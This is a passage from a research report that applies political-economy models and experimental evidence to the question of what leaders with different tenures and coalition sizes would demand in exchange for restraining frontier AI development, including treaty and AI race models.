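A small coalition also makes supporters loyal. A supporter who helps a challenger into power has only a W/S chance of a place in the new leader's lasting coalition, which is 1 per cent with ten places and a selectorate of a thousand. The incumbent can therefore keep her supporters while offering less than the challenger, and save the difference for a crisis. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues suggest that this reserve helps such leaders last longer, but only as speculation, because no incumbent ever loses office in their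 formal model.

In the model, patient supporters give more weight to the future rewards that only the incumbent can guarantee, so they stay loyal for smaller rewards today. Even if an autocrat is patient herself, her generals' patience might be what allows her to make an unpopular concession.

*Foreign Aid and Policy Concessions* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2007) models deals in which leaders of different countries exchange aid for policy concessions while trying to stay in office as long as possible. *A Political Economy of Aid* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2009) argues that a leader's willingness to concede depends on how easily she can compensate her supporters for the concession. A leader with a small coalition can do this with private goods, but one with a large coalition relies on public goods and finds it harder. The model predicts that poor countries with small coalitions will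 receive aid most often. Among recipients, the amount should rise with the size of the coalition, the country's wealth and the importance of the policy. The paper reports support for these predictions in data on aid from rich countries.

The $1,000 example roughly illustrates what this could mean for AI. Suppose that restraint costs every resident $20. A leader with ten supporters can compensate them for $200. A leader with a hundred would need $2,000 in cash, so she would do better to spend $1,000 on the public good. The first leader's price for restraint is therefore a fifth of the second's, even though no one in the example discounts the future.

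Tenure and coalition size can move the price in opposite directions. In the earlier calculation, the secure leader wanted 44.9 to give up an AGI payoff of 100 in year 10, and the insecure leader wanted 10.0. Suppose the insecure leader is a democrat and the secure leader is an autocrat who, because of her small coalition, needs only a fraction *k* of the compensation that a democrat with the same horizon would need. The autocrat then costs less than the insecure democrat if *k* is below 0.22. If the payoff comes in year 3, she costs less if *k* is below 0.64. The effect of coalition size that selectorate theory predicts is therefore most likely to outweigh the effect of tenure when leaders expect AGI soon.

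The discount for small coalitions depends on ordinary citizens bearing most of the loss. That could be different for frontier AI, because the generals, security chiefs and technology company owners in an autocrat's coalition might expect to receive much of the AGI payoff themselves. If each of the ten supporters stood to lose $150, the autocrat's price would be $1,500, more than the democrat's. A payer would need to know both how the country chooses its leaders and who expects to profit from AI.

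### Rulers who hold development back

Olson assumes that a ruler with a long horizon wants a richer country. Park (2024), in *A Theory of Developmental Dictatorship*, models a dictator whose country becomes harder to control as it grows. Each period the dictator divides tax revenue between personal consumption and infrastructure. Better infrastructure creates skilled jobs, and parents educate their children to compete for them. Education makes young people more likely to hold democratic values and to join protests, so the dictator's chance of surviving into the next period falls as infrastructure improves. In the main case, he invests heavily while the country is poor, then less and less, and the country eventually settles at a moderate level of development.

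Park then varies how many periods ahead the dictator looks. A dictator who considers only the next period ignores the lasting value of infrastructure and may plunder the country, as Olson would expect. But if a dictator looks at least two periods ahead and is heading for that moderate level, looking one period further lowers that level. He has more future income to protect, so he gives up growth to make it safer. Park illustrates this with the two Koreas. The North stayed poor under a hereditary regime, while the South grew rapidly under military rulers whose prospects were less secure. Park also suggests that Xi Jinping's longer rule could mean lower development in China. The model fits these cases, but many other explanations might fit them too.

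In Park's comparison model of a democracy, education has the opposite effect. Educated citizens restrain politicians from enriching themselves, so investment is low in a poor democracy and high in a developed one. *Divergence of Modernization* (Park, 2025) reports a similar contrast in a model where education builds both skills and civic culture. Under autocracy, growth is rapid at first, but the regime deliberately invests less as the threat to it increases.

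If frontier AI threatened a ruler in the same way, a farsighted autocrat might accept restraint for little or nothing in return. An AI programme needs skilled engineers and prosperous companies, and either could become a rival source of influence. But AGI could also work against Park's mechanism. If machines did most of the skilled work, a ruler could collect growing revenue without a growing educated middle class. A dictator who limits ordinary development for fear of that class might therefore want AGI even more.

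### When AI would keep the ruler in office

Growth can also strengthen a ruler. If a larger economy gives a dictator more with which to buy off opponents, his risk of overthrow falls as the capital stock grows. In models that assume this, there can be a threshold level of capital below which the dictator plunders the country because he expects to fall soon whatever he does. Above it, he invests, sometimes more than a government concerned only with citizens' welfare would, because investment lengthens his time in office. How long a leader expects to stay in office then depends partly on policy, so a payer can no longer infer from the leader's current risk of losing office what she would give up by restraining AI.

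Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's 2008 work on institutional change suggests how AGI might have this effect. Most tax revenue depends on healthy, informed people who work, and the freedoms that make them productive also help them to organise a revolt. Oil revenue and foreign aid need little of their labour. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith find that governments with such "free resources" tend to respond to revolutionary pressure by cutting public goods such as freedom of assembly and becoming more authoritarian, whereas governments without them provide more public goods and democratise. Their work does not discuss AI, but AGI that produced wealth with little human labour would resemble oil in this respect. An autocrat who accepted restraint would then give up some security as well as income.

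The earlier formula can include that loss. Suppose the secure leader values each year in office at 10, on top of an AGI payoff of 100 in year 10, and still has no legacy weight. If AGI would cut her yearly hazard from 5 to 2 per cent from that year on, her remaining time in office would be worth 200 at that point instead of 125. The difference is worth 33.7 today, so her price rises from 44.9 to 78.6. The insecure leader's price rises proportionally more, from 10.0 to 25.7, if AGI would cut her hazard from 20 to 2 per cent. If AGI would instead raise the secure leader's hazard to 10 per cent, as Park's mechanism might suggest, her price falls to 23.3. It would fall to zero if she valued a year in office at more than about 21.

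A payer who believes that a ruler wants AI for protection could offer other protection, such as a defence guarantee or help against coups. Money might also protect the ruler, since foreign aid is a free resource that a ruler can pass on to supporters. The payer would then be buying AI restraint partly by entrenching the ruler. In *A Political Economy of Aid*, aid-for-policy deals benefit both leaders and harm the recipient's citizens. A payment for AI restraint could also leave those citizens worse off, unless it averted a large enough danger.

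### Kinds of autocracy and democracy

Autocracies differ from each other as much as they differ from democracies. A personal ruler typically has a small coalition, no fixed end to her term and no dependable successor. With no heir to care about, she has little reason to value an AGI payoff that comes after her fall. In return for restraint, she would ask for something she can distribute herself, and how much she asks for depends on how secure she is now and how AI would affect that security.

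A hereditary monarch may demand more to give up a distant payoff. If he values his heirs' income as his own, the relevant risk is that the dynasty will fall. If that risk is 1 per cent a year, an AGI payoff of 100 in year 10 is worth 67.0 to him, however old he is. He would also be fairly content with payments spread over decades. Goldberg and Milchtaich remark that the birth of a child can turn a roving bandit into a stationary one.

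A ruling party can have a similarly long horizon if its senior members control policy and expect to keep their positions when the leader leaves. They would want a high price for giving up a distant payoff and could accept payment in instalments to the party or the state. A leader who comes to dominate the party may lengthen his own horizon while weakening the colleagues who would have held his successor to the agreement. Park describes China before Xi as having a collective leadership and leaders who served at most ten years, so the leader's horizon and the party's could differ considerably.

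Among democracies, a term-limited president knows her last day in office, while a prime minister usually doesn't. They also need coalitions of different sizes. The discussion of *Building Blocks of Politics*, a LessWrong overview of selectorate theory, quotes the theory's originators on parliamentary systems in which the candidate with the most votes wins each district. With two parties, a prime minister needs about half the votes in about half the districts, or roughly a quarter of the electorate or less. A president elected by a nationwide majority needs half. Selectorate theory would therefore make the prime minister's concession somewhat cheaper and let her reward particular districts, though the originators' statistical work at the time of their book did not distinguish between kinds of parliamentary system.

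Proportional representation complicates the comparison between democrats and autocrats. A coalition government may represent more than half of the voters, which should favour public goods. But Olson warns that small parties may represent only a tiny part of society and have little reason to care whether their demands harm everyone else. A small governing party could block an AI agreement until its own constituents got a share of the compensation.

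For an AGI payoff about ten years away, the theories imply the following prices and forms of payment.

| Theory | Who asks more for AI restraint | Preferred form of payment |
|---|---|---|
| Tenure alone | Leaders who expect to stay longer, so usually autocrats | Upfront if tenure is short; instalments are acceptable if it is long |
| Olson | Secure autocrats and dynasties more than threatened ones; a democratic majority more than an equally patient autocrat | Cash upfront for a threatened autocrat; long-term payments for a dynasty |
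| Goldberg and Milchtaich | Leaders with open-ended rule, if the payoff would come after the other leader's fixed last day | Payments conditional on compliance under open-ended rule; everything before the last day under a fixed term |
| Selectorate theory | Leaders with large coalitions, unless a small coalition expects much of the AGI payoff | Private benefits for small coalitions; public goods for large ones |
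| Park | Autocrats with shorter horizons, if AI would threaten the regime and they look at least two periods ahead | Money for the ruler's own use, not schools or infrastructure |
| AI lengthens the ruler's tenure | Autocrats who expect AI to protect them | Other protection, or money to pass on to supporters |

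## Models of treaties and races when leaders are impatient

So far, this report has considered what one leader would need in exchange for giving up AI. When two rivals agree to hold back, each also gets the other's restraint in return, and either can break the agreement. Most models of such bargains concern trade, war or pollution, but economists published several in 2026 that deal with AI directly. Impatience ruins agreements in some models, while in others it speeds them up, attracts more signatories or makes no difference.

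### Keeping a deal and getting one

Suppose two governments have agreed to hold back frontier AI. Either could secretly resume for a one-off gain of 30, but the other would find out and resume too, and both would lose 5 a year from then on. The secure leader from the earlier examples has an effective discount rate of 8 per cent, so she values that loss at 5/0.08 = 62.5 and keeps the agreement. The insecure leader, at 23 per cent, values the loss at about 22 and breaks the agreement. In repeated games without an outside enforcer, the standard result is that cooperation lasts only if the players care enough about the future.

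Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that states have to settle on terms before they can keep or break them. In his model, states first bargain over which deal to adopt, then play a repeated prisoners' dilemma in which each can cheat. A longer future makes the deal easier to enforce, but it also gives states a reason to bargain harder and put off agreement, because whoever wins the better terms will enjoy them for longer.

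In a simple waiting contest, two governments would together gain 10 a year from an agreement, but they are stuck on which of them gets 6 and which gets 4. Either leader can end the standoff by accepting 4, so she forgoes 4 a year by holding out. If the other side gives in, she gets an extra 2 a year for as long as she governs, which is worth 25 to the secure leader and 8.7 to the insecure one. The secure leader therefore keeps waiting if the other side gives in at a rate of at least 16 per cent a year, whereas the insecure leader needs a rate of 46 per cent. In the symmetric equilibrium, each side gives in at the rate that leaves the other indifferent between waiting and accepting 4. Two secure leaders then take about three years on average to agree, and two insecure leaders take about one.

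If this carries over to AI, an insecure leader would be quick to sign a treaty and to cheat on it. A secure leader would be more likely to comply but might haggle for years, during which both countries could keep developing AI. Fearon suggests that such hard bargaining helps explain damaging standoffs in trade and arms-control talks.

### Re-election can do the work of patience

Both results assume that a state is one player with one discount rate. Conconi and Sahuguet (2009) model politicians separately from the countries they run. They find that cooperation can be easier between leaders who face re-election than between leaders who never leave office, because voters can punish a politician who wrecks cooperation but nobody can punish a permanent ruler. In an earlier version with staggered terms, *Re-election Incentives and the Sustainability of International Cooperation* (Sahuguet and Conconi,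 2005), efficient cooperation lasts only if leaders can run for re-election.

Conconi, Sahuguet and Zanardi (2017), in *Electoral Incentives, Term Limits, and the Sustainability of Peace*, apply the idea to war. In their model a leader keeps the peace if the immediate gain from attacking is no larger than

δ · {L/(1 − δ) + Z · [*p*/(1 − *p*δ) − *q*/(1 − *q*δ)]}.

Here δ is the discount factor per period, L is the loss per period once both sides fight, and Z is the value of a period in office. The leader's chance of re-election is *p* while she keeps the peace and *q* after she breaks it.

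With the earlier gain of 30 and loss of 5, δ at 0.8 and Z at 10, the future loss is worth 20 today. This is less than the gain, so an autocrat whom nobody can remove attacks. If voters re-elect a peaceful leader with a probability of 80 per cent and an aggressive one with a probability of 50 per cent, the threat to an elected leader's career adds 11.1 to the loss. The total of 31.1 is just above the gain, so she does not attack. A president who cannot run again has no career to lose, so in the model she behaves like the autocrat.

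But voters may not treat AI restraint as they treat peace. If they rewarded a leader for breaking out of the agreement, and the two probabilities swapped places, elections would subtract 11.1 from the deterrent instead of adding it, leaving 8.9, well below the autocrat's 20. In the model, democracies therefore have the stronger deterrent only if their voters want the agreement to last.

It also gives leaders a full legacy weight for everything except the rewards of office. A president in her final term has a reason to keep the peace only because she still cares about a war that continues after she leaves. With a legacy weight of 0, she would have no reason to keep the peace in her last period, and the autocrat would be the more reliable partner.

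Elections can also damage cooperation. Conconi and Sahuguet find that if voters mainly remember recent results, leaders may "collude" to get re-elected at the expense of efficient cooperation between their countries, in which case term limits may help. For example, two leaders facing elections might agree to loosen an AI limit to encourage an investment boom.

### Treaties that tie a successor's hands

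In those models, a leader's career affects whether she keeps an agreement. In Harstad and Kessler's model of environmental policy, a possible change of government also affects whether she signs one. Turnover and polarisation create a present bias, β, which makes each government want its successors to cut pollution more than it will itself. A treaty that takes effect in the next period commits its successors to those cuts without placing any immediate burden on the present government.

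The usual theory of environmental treaties predicts that at most three countries will sign. Members have to cut pollution on one another's behalf, while countries outside enjoy the benefits free of charge. A present-biased government gains something extra from joining, control over its successors, so a larger group can hold together. If a unit of pollution does γ of damage at home and ε in every other country, the largest possible group is the largest whole number *m* for which

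*m* ≤ 2 + √[1 + (1 − β²)/(ε/γ)²].

Suppose that pollution does a tenth as much harm in each other country as at home, and that Δ, the extra value of a dollar to the party that spends it, is half of *b*, the benefit parameter in the formula for β. A party with an 80 per cent chance of holding power in a future period then has a β of 0.9, and six countries can sign. If its chance is only 40 per cent, β falls to 0.7 and nine can sign. Greater polarisation has a similar effect. If it raises Δ to 0.8 of *b* while the chance stays at 40 per cent, β falls to 0.52 and ten can sign.

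Signing a treaty does little good if later governments violate it. Harstad and Kessler assume that a violation ends the whole treaty with some probability, which is one half in their example with a discount factor of 0.9. If harm abroad is again a tenth of harm at home, their two conditions imply the following limits.

| Present bias β (1 = none) | Most countries that would sign | Largest group that would comply |
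|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | None |
| 0.9 | 6 | 8 |
| 0.7 | 9 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 18 |
| 0.2 | 11 | 7 |
| 0.1 | 12 | None |

A moderate bias helps compliance because a government that distrusts its successors has more to lose if the treaty collapses. But a very biased government cheats anyway, because the gains from cheating are immediate and the collapse comes later. Instability therefore makes treaties more durable up to a point, beyond which it causes them to fail.

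A government that can bind its successors by domestic law doesn't need a treaty to do it. Harstad and Kessler doubt that domestic promises work as well, because a government that breaks its predecessor's promise can make a new one and skip the punishment without having to persuade other countries, as it would under a treaty.

In their model, a government without present bias would never sign an agreement that requires the same of every member however many join. A government with a β of 0.7 would accept up to 86 per cent more pollution control than it would otherwise choose, even if no other country did anything in return, so its reservation price for that commitment is zero. At a β of 0.9, it would accept at most 22 per cent more.

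### Whether this holds between rivals

The numbers change a lot when countries affect one another strongly. If pollution harms every other country as much as the one that emits it, as with climate change, the formula never allows more than three signatories, however biased the governments are. That limit might not matter for AI, because an agreement between the two or three states at the frontier could be enough. Compliance is harder, because with equal harm at home and abroad, and the other values as in the table, two countries comply only if β is between about 0.26 and 0.85. Some political instability would still help two such rivals keep an agreement, but only within that range.

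An AI race differs from pollution in a more basic way, because what a president wants her successor to do about AI probably depends heavily on what the rival does. She might want the successor to hold back if the rival does and race otherwise. In Harstad and Kessler's model, the amount of pollution that suits one country doesn't depend on what the others emit. The result about signing for nothing in return is therefore unlikely to carry over to an AI race, since she would fear a treaty that bound her country whatever the rival did. The result may still apply to uses of AI that mostly harm the country that permits them, such as unsafe systems in its own hospitals or power grid.

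Conconi and Perroni's *Do Credible Domestic Institutions Promote Credible International Agreements?* also finds that countries may cooperate more easily if their governments cannot commit themselves at home. In its model, this is more likely when each country's policies strongly affect others. Governments must maintain a reputation both at home and abroad, and one that cheats can lose cooperation in both places. In Harstad and Kessler's model, by contrast, signatories take on heavier duties as spillovers grow, which makes staying outside the treaty more tempting. If AI restraint depended on a few governments protecting their reputations, strong rivalry might be less of an obstacle than the environmental model suggests.

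### When the next government can reopen the deal

*Reelection and Renegotiation* (2018) does not assume that a treaty binds the next government. Before an election, a domestic government and a foreign one negotiate a payment for carrying out a project. After the election, the agreed payment is the standing offer, but either side can propose a different one, and the new domestic government can abandon the project. In the AI case, the project would be restraint, and the foreign government would pay for it.

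If the terms don't affect the election, the incumbent's chance of losing it has no effect on the deal. The two governments agree whenever the project yields a joint gain at that date, and the payer offers the least that the present government will accept. This is consistent with the pricing formula because the model's project has its costs and benefits at each date, while AI restraint means giving up a payoff that may arrive years later.

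The result changes when voters consider the terms of the deal in choosing a party. All voters want as much as possible from the payer, and a party that dislikes the project can threaten more credibly to walk away. If the payer has offered little, voters may therefore elect the hostile party to get more. If the offer is generous, voters have less to gain from further bargaining and more to lose if the deal fails, so they move towards the party that is more likely to keep it.

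A payer who faces a friendly incumbent may thus offer more than her reservation price to help her win. If the election is close enough, the two may even sign a deal that leaves them jointly worse off at the time. A hostile incumbent has the opposite incentive, because good terms would help her opponent. She signs only if the project yields a joint gain and the election is not too near. The payer then keeps the whole gain.

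For AI, this would mean that an approaching election makes restraint easier to buy from a leader who already leans towards it and harder to buy from one who doesn't. To tell these cases apart, a payer would need to know each leader's leaning as well as how long they expect to stay in office.

Voters can also remove a government for accepting terms that look harsh to them. *Reelection and Renegotiation* gives the example of Greece, where the centre-left party PASOK negotiated the first bailout in 2010 and lost 119 seats at the next election. Syriza, which had opposed the terms, came to power in 2015 and immediately reopened negotiations.

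### A race against a safety threshold

The models of treaties say nothing about how danger builds up as AI improves. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, add this in a model prompted by calls from AI company leaders to slow down. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from a speed of 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, for instance the state of research on making AI safe, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. While the more capable firm is above the threshold, both firms face a hazard of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The hazard may grow with the distance above the threshold but never falls with it. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. (This β has nothing to do with present bias.)

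Fudenberg and Koh compare racing, in which both firms develop at full speed forever, with pacing, in which a firm that is ahead can slow down or pause while its rival and the safety threshold catch up. Both firms then advance at the speed of the threshold. Pacing works only if safety isn't too far behind, since otherwise the leading firm prefers to keep racing.

To find out which pattern can last, they convert the danger of a race into an effective hazard. This is the constant hazard that would make a race from the threshold worth the same to a firm as the actual race. They compare it with two cutoffs:

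- If the effective hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
- If it lies between that value and (1 − *g*)α, both are equilibria.
- If it is above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

The lower cutoff is the extra profit growth the firms get by racing together instead of pacing together. The upper cutoff is the growth a firm gives up if it slows down while its rival keeps racing. Between the two cutoffs, both firms would gain from pacing, but neither can bring it about alone. In one example, a leading firm that slows down while its rival races earns 0.340 for each unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.345 if it also races.

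If the hazard is constant above the threshold, impatience doesn't affect whether two tied firms at the threshold prefer permanent pacing to permanent racing. In units of current profit, each firm values pacing at 1/[*r* − *g*(α − β)] and racing at 1/[*r* − (α − β) + λ], where *r* is the discount rate and λ the hazard. The discount rate cancels when the two values are compared, so pacing is worth more whenever λ exceeds the lower cutoff. The hazard is at its full level from the start of the race, so even an impatient firm faces all of it.

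If the hazard grows with distance, an impatient firm gives less weight to the most dangerous part of the race. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with α = 2, β = 1, *g* = 1/2 and a hazard equal to 6.4124 times the distance. In this case, racing is an equilibrium when the effective hazard is below 1, and permanent pacing is one when it is above 0.5. At *r* = 3 the effective hazard is 0.90, so both are equilibria. It rises to 1.12 at *r* = 2, which rules out racing, and falls to 0.41 at *r* = 8, which rules out permanent pacing. Racing becomes an equilibrium at an *r* of about 2.5, and permanent pacing stops being one at about 6.5. Even at *r* = 8, the firms only slightly prefer racing, which they value at 0.135, to pacing, which they value at 0.133.

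These values of *r* are rates per unit of model time, not per year. One unit is the time a racing firm takes to add one unit of capability. In the example, a joint race lasting one unit multiplies profits by about 2.7 and carries about an 80 per cent chance of disaster. The players are firms, although Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to competition between the United States and China.

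A leader with no legacy weight counts payoffs only while she governs, so her effective discount rate could replace *r*. The result would then depend on how long a unit of model time lasts. If it lasts thirty years, the secure leader's 8 per cent a year becomes an *r* of 2.4, which rules out racing as an equilibrium, and the insecure leader's 23 per cent becomes 6.9, which rules out permanent pacing. If it lasts five years, even the insecure leader's rate is only 1.15, well inside the range that rules out racing. In this model, short tenure threatens restraint mainly when danger builds up slowly compared with a political career. Both players have the same *r*, so the model does not cover a secure autocrat facing a president who is about to leave office.

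Impatience also makes pacing harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag before a firm's new capability becomes visible and starts to earn profits. A firm that stops pacing can build a lead during that time. With a constant hazard of 0.75 and the other values as before, their formula implies that firms can sustain pacing with a lag of up to 0.27 units of time at *r* = 3, but only 0.09 at *r* = 8. Two impatient leaders would therefore need faster inspections than two patient ones, even with a constant hazard.

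### Races in which patience drops out

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models a race in which patience makes no difference. Two players compete to deploy AGI first, the winner takes almost everything, and a failure would ruin both. A player who waits may see the rival deploy and cause the same catastrophe. The loss from catastrophe therefore appears on both sides of the decision and cancels out, whatever the players' discount rates. A worse catastrophe doesn't deter either player, and it widens the range of conditions in which players deploy AGI at an expected loss.

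In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can restrain each other because they can pause, watch the rival and resume. Tan's model starts with a race already under way, in which deployment decides the outcome. An agreement signed years before AGI looks more like Fudenberg and Koh's game, but if it broke down shortly before AGI arrived, the situation might look more like Tan's.

One of Tan's remedies is compensation, in which the winner promises the loser a share of the prize, making it less important to come first. The loser would receive this share only after AGI arrived, so the promise would do little to restrain an insecure leader with a low legacy weight.

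Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, attribute racing to market structure and resources. In their model, firms in a large enough market race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. If governments behave the same way, longer terms in office would not by themselves slow a race.

### An agreement that runs out of time

Gan's model in *Agreements Have a Clock* is close to the bargain between states considered here. Two countries agree to pause and pay for monitoring, and either can restart if it catches the other cheating. But Gan takes each nation's gains and losses as given, so the model doesn't include leaders or their terms in office.

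During the pause, both countries' computing power keeps growing, so with every month that passes a secret programme could reach the frozen frontier faster. That leaves the other side less time to respond, and more monitoring is then needed to deter cheating. Cooperation stops being worthwhile when that monitoring costs more than either country gains from the agreement. In the main example this happens after 18.9 months. The insecure leader has about a 73 per cent chance of still being in office then, so an agreement could fail while the leaders who signed it are still in office.

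Short horizons might end cooperation sooner. Countries pay for monitoring immediately, but much of the benefit is a lower risk of later catastrophe. If both leaders counted the full cost of monitoring but only half of every other national gain and loss, the effect would be the same as doubling that cost. In Gan's example, doubling it rules out cooperation from the start, while halving it keeps cooperation going until month 31.8. Outside states that wanted a longer pause could therefore pay for part of the inspections, which would help leaders while they were still in office.

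### Why turnover helps in one model and hurts in another

Harstad and Kessler find that a government that may soon lose power is more eager to sign a treaty. In *Reelection and Renegotiation*, the prospect of losing power makes no difference unless the terms affect the election. Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about how firmly a treaty binds the next government. A leader who wants to control her successors gains little from terms that they can reopen immediately. AI restraint would probably fall between the two cases, because a successor could withdraw but would need time to rebuild a dismantled programme and might have to repay compensation. If withdrawal is difficult enough, an insecure leader who distrusts her successors has a reason to accept a lower price.

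The leader also has to want her successors to hold back. As in the comparison with forests, that depends on how soon leaders benefit from developing AI. If AI took years of expensive work to produce benefits, impatient governments would spend too little on it. A leader worried about this would want to commit her successors to a national AI programme, and she would demand more in return for signing a treaty that forbade one.

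The standard result changes for a similar reason when the gain from cheating is delayed. A leader who expects to leave soon has little to fear from later punishment, so she is likely to cheat if the gain is quick. But if a secret AI programme needed five years to produce anything useful, the gain would also come too late for her. On the figures used at the start, a breakout gain of 30 that arrived after five years would be worth 9.5 to the insecure leader today, which is less than the 22 at which she values the loss of the rival's restraint, even if the rival retaliated at once. She would then keep the agreement, unless she underestimated how long the programme would take.

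## Experiments and natural experiments on politicians and voters

In models of treaties and races, the modeller chooses how heavily leaders discount the future. Experiments can show whether patience and time in office change what real politicians do, and can help separate the effect of a leader's own time horizon from that of pressure from voters. The relevant experiments concern trade agreements, armed conflict, parliamentary work and environmental policy. None involves AI, so they apply to AI restraint only by analogy.

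### Patient officials and promises that may fail

Hafner-Burton, LeVeck and Victor (2015), in *How The Prospect of Non-Compliance Affects Elite Preferences for International Cooperation*, measured the patience of 95 members of the American policy elite, including former members of Congress, senior trade and Treasury officials, business executives and people from interest groups. They had 22 years of relevant experience on average. Each made 20 choices between $100 within 30 days and a larger sum within 60 days, and those who chose to wait more often were rated as more patient. The task measured ordinary impatience. Present bias probably had little effect because both payments lay in the future, and the risk of losing office had no effect because neither payment depended on keeping a job.

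These elites were more patient on average than the students and members of the public in earlier studies, but their patience varied widely, with clusters at both extremes. Two officials with the same prospects of staying in office could therefore want quite different prices for AI restraint.

Participants then read about a trade agreement. A random half were told that an independent body would promptly punish any country that broke the rules, and the rest that there was no formal punishment. They stated how likely they were to sign, choosing one of five bands of 20 percentage points. The researchers then told them that there was a 50 per cent chance that their own country would fail to meet its obligations, reminded them that this could damage its credibility, and asked again. The share who put their chance of signing above 60 per cent fell from 64 to 37 per cent, and the average answer dropped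 by about 15 percentage points. The drop was about 3 points larger with formal punishment, a difference that could easily be chance in a sample of this size.

Patience was associated with a larger difference. After accounting for each person's first answer and dislike of risk, Hafner-Burton and colleagues found an additional drop of about 11 points among people who were two standard deviations more patient. The researchers could not assign patience at random, as they did the punishment clause, so another trait of patient people might explain the result. They also recruited participants through professional networks, and asking them twice may have led some to try to look honest, although their answers were anonymous.

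Patience can make people less willing to cooperate. Suppose that joining an agreement is worth 1 a year more than staying out for as long as a country complies. In the year it defaults it gains 3, and in every later year it loses 2 because the others retaliate. The secure and insecure leaders from the earlier examples, with effective discount rates of 8 and 23 per cent, both expect their country to default after five years of compliance. The secure leader stays out because she values the gains from joining at 6.3 and the later losses at 16.1. The insecure leader signs because she values the gains at 4.3 and the losses at 2.4.

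Hafner-Burton and colleagues suggest this kind of reasoning as one explanation for their result, along with concern for reputation and a sense of obligation, but they can't distinguish among these explanations with their data. The example also substitutes a short tenure for impatience, which they did not test. Fearon expected patient governments to delay agreement by haggling over terms. In this experiment, patient participants grew more reluctant even though there were no terms to haggle over.

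A 50 per cent risk of default is plausible for AI restraint, since any successor could resume development. A patient leader might reject a generous package because she expects her country to break the agreement later. Paying her earlier would then not help much, and provisions that bind her successors would address her objection more directly.

### What decision-makers consider when outcomes are far off

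Patience may also affect which policies a leader considers. Dvir ran an experiment in which participants from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid tasks, first screened possible responses to an international conflict and then chose one. Dvir argues that people with long horizons keep more options, and more varied ones, because they will accept sacrifices now for a better outcome later and know that the later outcome is uncertain. Participants' time horizons directly affected which options they kept, and affected their final choice only through those options.

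Dvir uses a second experiment and a statistical analysis of leaders in international conflicts from 1918 to 2015 to examine what shapes leaders' time horizons. Dvir finds that the effect of a leader's personal traits depends on the situation, including what triggered the crisis and whether there is unrest at home. If the same is true of AI, a leader's horizon on the day she signs an AI restraint agreement may differ from her horizon a year earlier, even if her job is no less secure. However, the online participants had no office to lose, and military crises usually require faster decisions than AI restraint does.

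Dvir takes the definition of time horizons from the political scientists Krebs and Rapport, who brought construal-level theory from psychology into the study of foreign policy. The theory holds that people think about distant events in terms of their purpose and about near ones in terms of practical steps. A pause in AI development five years away would look like a way to make the world safer, while one next month would look like a list of data centres to close and companies to compensate. A leader who thought this way could sincerely agree to a future pause and then balk as it approached, much like a leader with present bias, but without discounting the future.

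The evidence for the theory is now much weaker. In *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2025) repeated an influential 1998 experiment on distance in time as part of a 78-laboratory project. The original experiment found a large effect of 0.92 standard deviations. The repeat, with 2,941 participants, found an effect of 0.08, with a 95 per cent confidence interval (0.003 to 0.16) that barely excludes zero. Three similar tests, on distance in space, social distance and likelihood, found no effect in the direction the theory predicts.

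A commentary, *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, attributes the failure to inattentive participants, poor translations and weak or confusing manipulations. It reports a reanalysis of some of the data and a new study, both of which find an effect of distance in time. The participants in the large project had a mean age of 21.6, so they are a poor guide to heads of government in any case. Calderon and colleagues tested only whether distance changes how people describe an action. To explain why a president changes her mind about a pause, the theory would also need that change in description to affect decisions.

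### A lottery for time in office

A natural experiment arises when chance or law gives otherwise similar politicians different amounts of time in office. *Term Length and the Effort of Politicians* (Dal Bó and Rossi, 2011) describes two such cases in Argentina.

When democracy returned to Argentina in December 1983, voters elected all 254 members of the lower house at once. The constitution required elections for half of the seats every two years, so half of the members had to begin with a two-year term instead of a four-year one. Each party's delegation from a province divided its members into two groups, and a public draw in January 1984 decided which group got the long term. In December 2001 the Senate used a similar draw to assign 71 senators terms of two, four or six years.

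Dal Bó and Rossi compared the members' work over the first two years, when all of them were in office. J-PAL's *Term Length and the Effort of Politicians in Argentina*, a summary of the study, puts the effect of a longer term on an index of legislative effort at 0.21 standard deviations in the lower house and 0.46 in the Senate. In the lower house, members with four-year terms attended 57 per cent of committee meetings, against 51 per cent for the others. They also got nearly twice as many of their own bills passed, though that amounts to only 0.67 of a bill each.

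Campaigning does not seem to explain the gap, even though members with two-year terms soon had to fight an election. The gap did not widen in the second year, when they would have been campaigning. Senators with six-year terms also worked harder than those with four-year terms in the first two years, before either group had begun to campaign. In an earlier version, *Term Length and Political Performance* (2008), Dal Bó and Rossi also checked whether those who drew shorter terms worked less because they were discouraged, and found no sign of it.

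They conclude that legislators treat their work as an investment. A bill took 327 days on average from introduction to approval, not counting preparation, so members with two-year terms had little time to enjoy the results. Only 25 per cent of the legislators in the sample won re-election. If every member had that chance at each later election, and every later term lasted four years, members who drew two-year terms could expect 3.3 years in office and those who drew four-year terms could expect 5.3. With a 90 per cent chance each time, the figures would be 38 and 40 years, and the draw would hardly matter. The draw did have less effect on members with safe seats.

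This study comes closer than the others to changing only the survival horizon, and it supports the assumption behind the pricing formula. Politicians with more time ahead of them put more effort into work with later benefits, so they would presumably ask for more in return for giving up a later benefit. The lottery also postponed the winners' next election, and some theories predict that politicians work less hard when voters can't remove them soon. The effect of the longer horizon must therefore have been larger than any such drop in effort.

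The size of the effect is harder to apply to AI. Attendance and bills can't be converted into a discount rate, and a delay of 327 days is short compared with the delays that matter for AI. Under the pricing formula, the secure leader values a payoff one year away only 1.2 times as much as the insecure leader does, so tenure should matter more for a distant AGI payoff than it did for Argentine bills. Nobody has tested that, and a politician might ignore payoffs that distant altogether.

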